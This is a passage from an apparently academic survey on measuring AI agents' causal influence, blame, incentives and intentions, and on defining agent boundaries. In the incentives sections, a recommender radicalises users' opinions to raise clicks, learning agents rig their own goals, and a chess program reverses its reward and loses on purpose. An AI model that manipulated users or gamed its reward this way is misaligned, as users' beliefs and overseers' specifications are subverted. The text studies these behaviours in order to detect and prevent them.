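for every setting c of the variable's direct causes. Here f is the variable's equation and u is its noise. If the variable is blood pressure and the order runs from low to high, a larger noise value never lowers the pressure, whichever treatment the patient gets. Under this condition, ordinary records are enough to calculate the effect.

The condition is a substantial assumption. If the coin Z in MASKED is part of the noise, a larger Z raises Y when A = 0 and lowers it when A = 1, so no ordering of the values satisfies the condition. An analyst who assumed it would see that Y is 1 half the time for either action and conclude that A never makes a difference. The analyst couldn't detect this mistake from the records. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that any multi-agent decision process of this kind can be written in a form that satisfies the condition,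 so the assumption restricts only the counterfactuals, which nobody observes.

The researchers tested how much the assumption matters in a simulation where six agents move through a small network and try to end up two to a node. Each agent moves at random 5 to 30 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. From 500 failed runs, the researchers picked 854 alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.75, and calculated the effect through every possible combination of the other agents. Estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rates of random movement were off by up to 5 percentage points. Putting the values in the wrong order often caused large errors, but reversing the correct order did little harm, which makes sense because reversing both the order and the noise gives the same model.

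In the sepsis simulation, a parameter μ sets how much the clinician trusts the AI. The researchers generated 100 failed treatments for each value of μ and found 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. At μ = 0.6, a fairly high level of trust, close to 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, most of the benefit of a better recommendation came from the clinician's reaction to it. The average effect through the clinician fell as trust increased and was 0 for a clinician who accepted every recommendation, although path-specific effects were still positive for that clinician.

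The true causal model is unknown in this simulation, so the researchers had to choose an order for the values. Five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar results, but the network experiment shows that this stability can't be assumed outside the sepsis simulation. The "clinician" was a trained policy with a trust setting, and real doctors may respond to advice less consistently.

### Splitting an effect between agents and circumstances

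Other agents' responses are only part of the story, because an action also changes the world directly. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate the two parts. Let Y₀ be the actual outcome and Yₐ the expected outcome if the agent had taken action a instead. Let Yₘ be the expected outcome in a mixed world, where the agent keeps its original action but everyone later acts as they would have after a. Then

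Yₐ − Y₀ = (Yₘ − Y₀) − (Yₘ − Yₐ).

The left-hand side is the total counterfactual effect. The first bracket is the effect that passes through all the agents' later actions. The second is the "reverse state-specific effect", the change from undoing the action a but keeping everyone's later responses to it. Once the mixed world is defined, the theorem takes one line of algebra to prove, and estimating that world is the hard part.

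In one simulated sepsis case, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and the treatment failed. Had the clinician overridden the advice and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this 0.82, about 0.374 passed through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and the other 0.446 through the patient's condition.

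The split depends on which part one calculates first. Suppose an action can produce an outcome directly or through another agent's response, and either route is enough. The mixed world already contains the outcome, so the formula assigns the whole effect to the agents. If the outcome needs both routes, the mixed world doesn't contain it, and the formula assigns the whole effect to the circumstances. This is the BACKUP problem with routes in place of agents. Reversing the order of calculation would reverse both answers, and averaging the two orders would give each route half of the effect.

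The paper then uses the Shapley value to divide the agents' part among them. For each group of agents, v(S) is the effect that passes through that group, while everyone outside it repeats their actual actions. This settles what the absent agents do, at the cost of some strange combinations in which people carry on with a plan that no longer fits the situation. The Shapley value is the only method that meets four requirements:

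- The shares add up to the total.
- An agent that contributes nothing gets nothing.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
- An agent's share depends only on its own contributions, and never falls when they rise.

In the sepsis case, the AI's later responses accounted for more of the agents' part of the effect than the clinician's did. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses might bear only 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision at step 10.

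A second method divides the part due to circumstances among the intermediate states, in proportion to how much knowing each state's noise would reduce the variance of the estimate. In the same case, it assigned nearly all of that part to the patient's condition at step 13.

The researchers also ran the method on 600 failed treatments, from which they selected 8,728 alternative actions. The Shapley shares added up to the joint effect of the clinician and the AI, while the separate effects through each differed from it by up to 95 per cent when added together. The clinician's share again fell to zero as trust became complete.

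In another experiment, a language model directed two simulated robots that collect and deliver objects. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to fetch, and the language model responded by sending the robot to the green delivery point. That robot received the agents' entire share of the effect. The other robot received none because it hadn't reacted. The language model had reacted, but it also received none because it can act on the world only through the robots.

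This result follows from the definition, since the instructions make no further difference once the robot's movements are given. But it seriously limits the definition's use for measuring the influence of AI systems. An adviser whose every instruction people obey would get a share of zero, and the people who obeyed would get all of the influence. The comparison with and without the agent had the same effect on Oberman's adviser when people's reactions were held fixed.

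### When the record stops being informative

All these counterfactuals infer the noise from the record of what happened, then replay events with a different action. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) found in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that, in a popular type of model, the replay can diverge so far from actual events that the record no longer provides any information about the replay.

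The model is called the Gumbel-max model. It gives each possible next state s its own random number Gₛ, and the next state is the one with the largest value of

log p(s | present state, action) + Gₛ.

Observing the next state gives us information only about the random numbers of the states that could have come next. If the actual and replayed situations at some step have no possible next states in common, the record of that step leaves the replay's probabilities unchanged. We are then asking what usually happens to patients in such a condition, not what would have happened to this patient.

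The water tank shows how much this depends on how the model represents noise. Suppose the level is really 3, the valve is open, and the town draws 1, so the next level is 4. In the replay, the level is 9 and the valve is shut, so the next level will be 9 or 8. In the tank's own equation, the noise is the town's draw, which would have been the same at any level, so the replay goes to 8. In a Gumbel-max model of the same tank, the observed step gives information only about levels 4 and 5, so 8 and 9 are equally likely. Noise monotonicity, with the levels in their natural order, would also give 8. Assuming more about the noise can therefore sometimes prevent drift, but transition probabilities alone can't show that the assumption is right.

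Kazemi and colleagues instead restrict the replay. In their definition, the record has an immediate influence on a step if the actual and replayed situations share a possible next state. K-step influence requires that this be possible at least once within the next k steps. A smaller k keeps the replay closer to the record.

They tested the restriction in three simulations. On a four-by-four grid, the recorded agent fell into a trap at time 3. Replays with k up to 6 couldn't do better, but from k = 7 the agent could reach its goal. In an epidemic with one infected person and nine susceptible ones, the recorded policy was to do nothing for seven steps. Without the restriction, changing the first action to vaccinate the infected person stopped the epidemic at once. In a sepsis simulation, k = 3 was enough to get the best possible result for a patient whose treatment had merely gone badly, but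 avoiding a catastrophe required a much larger k.

This makes it hard to attribute long-run effects. Changing the most influential actions tends to take the replay furthest from what happened, and the record then soon loses its value. Suppose someone claims an AI system's decision in its first year explains a town's prosperity twenty years later. After enough drift, the replay compares the real town with an average of simulated towns. That average can still be useful for judging a policy, but it provides much weaker support for dividing responsibility for this particular town's history among the agents involved. Restricting the replay to small departures doesn't solve the problem, because it excludes the decisions that mattered most.

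### Who chooses the variables

A more basic objection to actual causation is that adding a variable to the model can change the verdict. Suppose we add a variable to BACKUP that is 1 when B acts alone, and let Y be 1 if either A or this new variable is 1. Every combination of actions still produces the same outcome. But the new variable is actually 0, and if we hold it there and set A to 0, Y becomes 0. A is now a cause by itself, and B is not part of any cause. Adding a variable for A acting alone instead would reverse the roles of A and B.

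Halpern discusses the same construction for a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist alone would have been enough to start. He considers it desirable because someone who includes the variable presumably cares whether the lightning was involved. This is reasonable when the modeller is a disinterested investigator. But when two companies dispute which of their AI systems caused an accident, each will propose the variables that favour its own case, and the definition doesn't rule out either model.

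Degrees of responsibility depend on the model too. Suzy's responsibility for the broken bottle is 1/2 if the model records only the throws. It is 1 if the model also records the hits, because we can then hold Billy's miss fixed. It is 1/2 again if we rule out the possibility of a perfect throw missing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a starker case, in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both support the winner. If voters must cast all their votes the same way, the second voter has no responsibility for the result. If they may split their votes, the second voter's responsibility is 1/2 even though neither voter did so, because the first could have divided the 1,000 evenly and made the second decisive.

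### What counts as normal

Halpern concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that causation must involve more than the structural equations. He therefore added a ranking of how normal different situations are, an approach he later developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A counterfactual situation can then establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

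He applies this to a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison to make the bodyguard look good, but only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so every version of the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. Most people would disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. The ranking solves this, because an assassin who added the poison without the antidote there would be behaving abnormally.

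THERMOSTAT has the same structure. Suppose the disturbance D is 1, so the agent sets A = 1 and Y stays at 0. The agent's action is a cause of Y staying at 0, because Y would have been 1 if A had been 0. But if we hold A at 1 and set D to 0, Y also becomes 1. The disturbance is therefore also a cause of Y staying at 0, which is like saying that a cold night caused a heated room to stay warm.

A ranking of normality can exclude the disturbance as a cause, because a controller that acts when there is nothing to correct breaks its rule. But a controller that does nothing when D = 1 also breaks its rule, and the agent counted as a cause because of that situation. If both situations are abnormal, the agent no longer counts as a cause of the stability it maintains. Excluding only the disturbance requires treating inaction as normal for a controller and unneeded action as abnormal. It is far from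 obvious that inaction is normal for an AI system that has run a town's water supply for ten years.

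## Influence that an agent has a reason to exert

Responsibility and Shapley shares depend on what the agents did and what followed, not on whether any of them stood to gain. Suppose a recommender system, which chooses the posts that people see on a website, makes its users' political opinions more extreme. This may be a by-product of showing people posts they enjoy, or it may serve the system's goal, if people with extreme opinions click more often. The effect on opinions can be the same in both cases, but knowing which case applies helps predict the system's behaviour. A more capable system will probably find ways to increase an effect that it gains from and to get round attempts to block it, but it has no such reason to do this when the effect is a by-product.

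### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. A decision node represents the agent's choice, utility nodes represent the quantities it tries to maximise, and chance nodes represent everything else. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent observes before choosing. Every node except the decision node has an equation, as in a structural causal model, and a policy supplies the equation for the decision node.

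Analysts traditionally used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to predict what a trained system will do, assuming it follows an optimal policy. Their main example is a recommender that uses a model of the user's original opinions to choose which posts to show. Its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions.

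### Instrumental control incentives

The test in an early version of this theory, from 2019, was whether an agent would benefit from being able to set a variable at will. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) considered this test too broad. A chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring one about.

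The later definition therefore considers only what the agent's own action can do. Suppose the agent has observed s and follows an optimal policy. Let Xₐ be the value that a variable X would have had if the agent had taken action a instead. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some a and every optimal policy,

E[ U(Xₐ) | s ] ≠ E[ U | s ].

Here U is the utility, and U(Xₐ) is the utility when X takes the value Xₐ while the agent's real action affects everything else as usual. The difference between the two sides is the part of the action's effect on utility that passes through X.

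Suppose political posts agitate a calm user and apolitical posts leave the user calm. The table gives the probability of a click in three versions of this world.

| Effect of agitation on clicks | Political posts, calm user | Political posts, agitated user | Apolitical posts, calm user | Apolitical posts, agitated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
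| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In every version, political posts agitate the user and get a click rate of 0.7, while apolitical posts leave the user calm and get a click rate of 0.5. The system therefore always shows political posts and always has the same influence on the user's opinions. To check for a control incentive, we keep the political posts but give the user the calm opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. In versions where agitation raises clicks, the click rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 or 0.6, so there is a control incentive. If agitation has no effect on clicks, the rate stays at 0.7 and there is no control incentive.

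Often nobody knows these numbers, but the diagram alone can rule out an incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram is compatible with a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. If no path leads from the decision to X, Xₐ is the same as X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't change the utility. If a path does run from the decision through X to a utility node, one can choose equations in which each variable on the path copies the one before, and these produce an incentive. In the recommender's diagram, the user's influenced opinions are on such a path, but the original opinions are not, because the posts can't change them.

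A path from an agent's action to Y shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 when Y = 1 and 0 otherwise. The path exists in COPY, MASKED and BACKUP, but A, considered alone, has a control incentive on Y only in COPY. In MASKED, an agent that can't see the coin gets an average utility of 1/2 whatever it does, and in BACKUP the other agent has already secured Y = 1. In PREDICTOR, no path leads from the last-minute action to Y, so the diagram rules out the incentive.

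Everitt and colleagues also use the test to redesign the recommender. They would reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Influenced opinions would then no longer affect the reward, so the system would have no reason to change opinions, but they may change anyway. In the table, this means rewarding the system according to the columns for a calm user. If agitation adds 0.3 to the click rate, the system switches to apolitical posts, which now score 0.5 against 0.4 for political posts. In the other two versions, it keeps showing political posts, and the user still becomes agitated.

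### Impact incentives

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis, adds a concept for this remaining effect. Its chapter "Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact" is an extended version of the 2021 paper. There is an impact incentive on X, relative to a baseline policy b, if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[ δ(X under π, X under b) ] > c,

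where δ is a distance and c is a threshold. It doesn't matter whether the agent gains anything from the change. With apolitical posts as the baseline, all three versions of the recommender have an impact incentive on opinions. (The printed definition applies only to variables that the decision can't affect. This must be a slip, because the accompanying theorem requires the opposite.)

The test on the diagram is correspondingly weaker. X and some utility node must both be downstream of the decision, but X need not lie between the decision and the utility node. A utility node must be downstream because otherwise every policy would be optimal, including the baseline.

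This definition is close to the comparison between the world with and without the agent, restricted to agents that act optimally. Like that comparison, it depends on the choice of baseline and distance. If a designer subtracts the distance from the agent's reward, as in research on side effects, the penalty becomes part of the agent's utility and creates a new path from the decision through opinions to utility. The agent then has a control incentive on opinions, the variable the designer wanted to protect.

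Carey thinks this is sometimes desirable. If political activists are flooding a site with extremist posts, its owners may want the recommender to keep the posts from changing users' opinions. If the only worry is deliberate manipulation, it is better to remove the path, which leaves users free to develop new interests on their own.

### Intention to influence

When agitation adds 0.1 to the click rate, the recommender has a control incentive on opinions, but this isn't why it shows political posts. It would show them even if everyone stayed calm, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. A definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, captures this difference. Roughly, an agent that takes action a intends to influence X if it would accept some other action, provided that X turned out as it does under a. In symbols,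 for some action a′ in a set of reference actions,

E[ U(a) ] ≤ E[ U(a′, with X = Xₐ) ].

If agitation adds 0.3 to the click rate, apolitical posts shown to a user who was agitated anyway would get a rate of 0.8. This is more than 0.7, so the system intends to influence opinions. If agitation adds only 0.1, the same posts would get 0.6, so the system doesn't intend to influence opinions.

Some actions have several purposes. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so neither death passes the test alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore apply the test to sets of variables. Louis intends to influence every variable in a set that passes, provided that no smaller part of the set would pass, a condition that excludes by-products.

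The result depends on the reference actions. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, instead of one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the reference action is not working, but only to impress her if it is taking the other job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend this flexibility because people treat some things as given, but it is another form of the baseline problem.

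The definition can also miss an intention. In the version where agitation adds 0.3, if agitated users clicked on apolitical posts only 30 per cent of the time, guaranteed agitation would no longer make those posts an acceptable alternative. The system then wouldn't count as intending to influence opinions. But it would still show political posts only because they agitate people, since with a calm user they would do worse than apolitical ones (0.4 against 0.5). Carey's "subtractive" version of intention handles this case, because it counts an effect on X as intended if the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative without that effect.

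Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say that an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable, it considers the outcome possible, and no other possible outcome is better for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a counterexample to this definition. Suppose a recommender maximises viewing time, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. No outcome is better for the system than this one, although the system can't make the user fall asleep. The definition implies that the system intends the user to "watch" while asleep but doesn't intend an awake user to watch.

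Their repair is to guarantee the outcome only in the smallest set of circumstances that would make another policy just as good. Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and will watch anything that is either of the preferred kind or addictive. The system shows addictive content, and the alternative is always to show comedy. The alternative would be just as good if a user who prefers drama were certain to watch. Relative to that alternative, the system intentionally causes drama fans to watch, but not comedy fans, because they would have watched anyway, and the same is true of sleepers.

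Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world. This rules out the sleeping user, but it has an odd consequence in BACKUP. If two assassins fire at the same victim, and each is certain that the other will fire and that one bullet is enough, neither intentionally causes the death, a conclusion most courts would reject.

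### Agents that can choose what they will learn to want

Developers often have a system learn its goal from people's feedback, because they can't write the goal down. If the system acts while it learns, it may be able to influence the feedback, and so its own goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The banker's goal is easier to achieve and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, and has in effect chosen its own goal.

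The child will even accept a loss to do this. Suppose the child loses 1 by asking the mother, under either goal. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, although asking the father would be better for both a banker and a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if it has the form

P(R | h) = ∑ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

R is a goal, h is the complete history of actions and observations, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The probabilities P(R | μ) are fixed in advance. The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change which goal is correct there. An earlier forum post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, describes this as learning whose result depends only on an outside fact the agent can't control. The child's learning process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree.

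Suppose the parents' answers are instead two independent coin tosses. Each goal then has a probability of 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues call this "unriggable", because the child can't push the average result in either direction. But the process is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of the banker's goal by asking the mother and of the doctor's goal by asking the father. The probability of the banker's goal would have to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the environment alone doesn't determine it.

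Unriggable processes can still have very bad results. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The probability that it will be rewarded for a white victory is 1/2 either way. But the program will choose to reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The rule that sets the goal is the same as in MASKED, with the program's choice as A and the coin as Z, so comparing the probabilities of each goal again misses the influence.

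Armstrong and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite an unriggable process as an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards, if the set of possible environments is large enough. For the child with coin-tossing parents, the correct goal when both say "banker" becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The rewriting doesn't change the best policy, so the chess program would still reverse its reward and play to lose. An uninfluenceable process is therefore safe only if the goals it assigns to each environment are the ones the designers meant.

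Another problem appeared in a gridworld experiment where the agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced its reward by 0.1. If the agent asked neither parent what to become, it gave each goal a probability of 1/2. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. It calculated that this was worth 4.9, but under the doctor's goal it was worth −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

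The proposed solution is to give the agent the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, its goal could be whatever people would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but would gain nothing from it. The baseline is again the world without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

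Readers of the forum post disagreed about whether there is always a fact to learn. One argued that people's preferences about the distant future don't yet exist in enough detail and will emerge only through reflection. Another replied that these preferences are already implicit in how people's brains work. If the first reader is right, any learning process helps to create the preferences it is supposed to discover, and the designers have to decide which influences on people's reflection are acceptable.

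### The size of the influence and the agent's real goal

None of the tests on diagrams measures how large an influence is, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can't compare the strength of different incentives. One can use the equations to calculate how much utility the agent would lose without the influence, which is 0.3 or 0.1 in the recommender example, but this measures the influence's value to the agent rather than its size. A recommender that radicalised a whole country for a tiny increase in clicks would have a weak incentive and an enormous influence. I think the path test is most useful for deciding which links to examine first. Another measure, such as the change in opinions relative to a baseline, can then determine the size of the influence.

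The definitions also assume that the analyst knows the agent's utility function. (POWER avoids this by averaging over many goals, but it then measures what the agent could achieve, not what it has a reason to do.) For a trained system, the reward used in training may be a poor guide to that function. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. A diagram with the coin as the utility node would have given the agent the wrong goal.

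Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test that doesn't require a utility function. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that this agrees with their other definition when the agent adapts optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. The CoinRun agent didn't change course, so it didn't intend to get the coin. In another test, GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help, but gave advice about aspirin once the user said an ambulance was coming, so by this test it had intended to get the user an ambulance.

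The test can fail when the guarantee also gives the agent new information. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence revealed what the text was about.

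Even when the reward is known, the result depends on what the analyst treats as the agent. Carey considers a system that learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and the total reward is its utility, it can have a control incentive on the future state of its environment, because that state affects later rewards. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, and its utility is the estimate, the future state is a side effect and the incentive disappears, even though the machine and its effects on the world are the same in both diagrams.

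## Finding the agent inside a model that does not mark it

Every measure so far starts from a model in which the agent's actions are already labelled. A physical model contains only states and laws, like the water tank's table of transitions, and has no such labels. With AI systems the labelling is also a practical problem, because an operator can move a running program to another server, start a thousand copies of it, or split it over many machines. If an analyst defines the agent as the memory of server 12, the definition is right only until the program moves, after which it describes whatever else runs on that server.

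### Two boundaries in one grid

In a three-by-three grid, each cell holds 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes the value its left-hand neighbour held at the previous step. The three cells on the left edge have no left-hand neighbour, so each takes its value from a new fair coin toss. Two analysts agree that the centre cell belongs to the agent, but one draws the agent's boundary around the middle row and the other around the middle column.

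If the column is the agent, setting its three cells determines the three cells to their right one step later, so the information flow to the environment is 3 bits. If the row is the agent, the flow is 0, because no cell outside the row copies a cell inside it. Both analysts describe the rule correctly. The flow also depends on the time horizon. After two steps, the column's old values have left the grid, so the flow from that one setting is 0.

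One might hope that only a real agent has a proper interface with its surroundings. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* states the requirement exactly. Let X be the agent's state, E the environment's state, and Π(X) and Π(E) the parts of each that the other side can register. Then

Xₜ₊₁ is independent of Eₜ, given Xₜ and Π(Eₜ),
Eₜ₊₁ is independent of Xₜ, given Eₜ and Π(Xₜ).

Both the row and the column meet these conditions, and so does every other division of the grid if Π may include the whole state. Requiring a narrow interface wouldn't help much, because the row has the narrowest one possible (nothing passes in or out) but no influence.

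### Entities as patterns in a Markov chain

A fixed set of cells is a poor description of anything that moves, such as the gliders in rule 54. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) therefore describes entities as patterns in a multivariate Markov chain. In such a chain, a set of variables updates together, with probabilities that depend only on the previous step. A pattern gives values to some of the variables at some of the times, such as "the left cell is 1 now and the middle cell is 1 at the next step". An entity-set is a list of the patterns that count as entities.

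It isn't obvious how anything in such a model could act. In the doctoral thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Biehl points out that only the transition matrix, the table of probabilities for each step, makes anything happen, so the entities inside the chain can't. An entity also already contains the results of whatever it did. Biehl and Polani solve this by comparing the entity with others that could have been in its place. An entity x performs an action at time t if the entity-set contains an entity y that meets four conditions.

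1. y occurs in a different history, which has a nonzero probability.
2. x and y occupy the same variables at time t.
3. Everything outside them is the same at time t in both histories.
4. x and y differ at time t + 1.

Since the surroundings are identical at time t, no observer there could have predicted which of the two would follow. An action in this sense is an event that is unpredictable from the entity's surroundings.

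Biehl and Polani show that an agent defined as a fixed set of variables M in an environment E performs actions exactly when H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) > 0, meaning that the state of the environment leaves some uncertainty about the agent's next state. In the grid, this criterion reverses the ranking by influence.

| Boundary | Information flow to the environment | Uncertainty about the agent's next state, given its surroundings | Performs actions |
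|---|---|---|---|
| Middle row | 0 | 3 bits | Yes |
| Middle column | 3 bits | 0 | No |

The row acts at every step, since its values come from its own coin tosses, but it affects nothing outside. The column only copies the cells to its left, so it never acts, even though it determines three cells at every step. The AI system at the water tank never acts either, because the water level determines what it does. So the definition measures an entity's independence from its surroundings more than its influence on them. An older construction that Biehl and Polani also describe is more useful for measuring influence. It treats two states of the agent as the same action if they have the same effect on the environment. By this standard, the column has eight possible actions and the row has only one.

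The definition by patterns handles agents that move, grow or copy themselves. If a program may or may not copy itself to a second server, its two possible continuations occupy different variables. Biehl and Polani call this an "extent action". A model with a fixed set of agent variables can't represent such actions.

But the entity-set has to come from somewhere else. Biehl's thesis proposes using "completely locally integrated" patterns. Roughly, these are more probable than they would be if their parts were independent, however one divides them. For example, a 1 that travels across the grid from left to right has a probability of 1/2, but treating its parts as independent gives 1/4 or less for any division. This travelling 1 also performs actions, because a 0 could have been in its place with the same surroundings. Few people would call it an agent. Biehl and Polani expect that a better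 choice of entity-set, or a definition of goal-directedness that they don't yet have, would exclude cases like this.

### Boundaries as directed Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once we know the values of those variables, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) credit the literature on the free energy principle, a theory of how living things persist, with characterising "sensory" and "active" variables in the blanket. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses a similar division to define the boundaries of living systems, including organisations and humanity as a whole.

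Critch divides the state of the world into the viscera V (the inside), the active boundary A, which the inside mainly controls, the passive boundary P, which the outside mainly controls, and the environment E. For the AI system at the water tank, V could be the program's memory, P the reading on the level gauge, A the signal to the valve, and E everything else. Real boundaries leak, so he measures the leaks in each direction:

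infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),
exfiltration = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ).

Agg combines the steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. The choice can greatly change the result. If one bit leaks in only one step out of a thousand, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit.

Suppose a neighbour using an electricity meter can correctly guess a random bit of the program's memory nine times in ten. If the guess is the only leak, exfiltration at that step is 0.53 bits. The memory has affected the outside world by a route other than the valve signal.

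These amounts measure leakage rather than influence. A system that controlled the whole town would have zero exfiltration if all its effects went through the valve signal. The two numbers are still useful for checking a boundary before applying another measure to it. If exfiltration is high, a measure based only on the valve signal will miss some of the system's influence.

Critch adds that a living system makes decisions that keep its boundary intact. A decision rule here predicts the next V and A from the present V, A and P, without using E. The rule can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. The system's choices must also keep the rule reasonably accurate in later steps, so the definition partly refers to itself.

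One objection is that mutual information depends on which histories are likely. A server room with an unlocked door looks as secure as one with a locked door if nobody tries to get in. For this reason, a reader of Critch's work argued that boundaries should depend on what happens under interventions. That would bring the measure closer to causal strength, but someone would have to choose which interventions to consider.

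Readers also disagreed about whether a Markov blanket can follow something that moves. If each variable describes a small region of space, no fixed set of variables surrounds a grasshopper that might jump either left or right. But Critch's four parts don't have to be regions. V could be "the memory of whichever server is running the program". This solves the movement problem, but whoever defines V this way must already be able to recognise the program. The division into four parts is an input to the method, as the entity-set was for Biehl and Polani.

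### Cartesian frames

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a forum post, criticises the usual models for treating the agent and environment as basic and for allowing only one way of dividing the world into variables. It instead makes each division explicit and studies how the divisions relate. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that maps each pair (a, e) to a world a·e in W. A frame can be written as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and the resulting worlds in the cells.

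Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a talk with the same title, defines control for a set S of worlds:

- The agent can ensure S if some option a gives a·e in S for every e.
- The agent can prevent S if some option a gives a·e outside S for every e.
- S is controllable if the agent can both ensure and prevent it.

In the talk's first example, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

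| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The agent can ensure "umbrella" with the first row and prevent it with the second, so both carrying an umbrella and not carrying one are controllable. Rain is neither ensurable nor preventable, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one. If the agent sees the weather first, it gains the options of carrying the umbrella only in rain or only in sun, which let it also control whether the umbrella matches the weather. Similarly, in MASKED, an agent can control the light only if it sees the hidden coin first.

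BACKUP shows why the definition has two halves. If B may or may not act, A can ensure that Y = 1 by acting, but can't prevent it, because B might act. Y is therefore not controllable for A alone, though it is controllable if the agent is A and B together.

Because a frame contains no probabilities, a single possibility can remove all control, however unlikely it is. Garrabrant adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born, so every row now contains the meteor world. The agent can't ensure any set of worlds that excludes the meteor world or prevent any set that includes it, so no set is controllable. Deleting the column restores control, but then whoever builds the frame is deciding which possibilities to ignore.

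An agent's control also depends on how finely the worlds are described, and the framework includes functions that turn detailed worlds into coarser ones. Suppose the coarser worlds record only whether the person gets wet. Carrying the umbrella ensures staying dry, but no option ensures getting wet, since the sun might shine. The agent therefore controls nothing in the coarse frame, even though it controlled whether it carried an umbrella in the detailed one.

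Controllability is a yes-or-no matter, but one can sometimes rank agents. A morphism from frame C to frame D consists of a function g from the options of C's agent to those of D's agent, and a function h from the states of D's environment to those of C's, such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f

for every option a in C and every environment f in D, where ⋆ is the function that gives D's worlds. If a morphism exists, D's agent is at least as strong as C's. For instance, a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway becomes at least as strong by discovering a country road, because both old options are still available with the same results. The ranking doesn't measure how much stronger one agent is, and many pairs of agents have no morphism in either direction.

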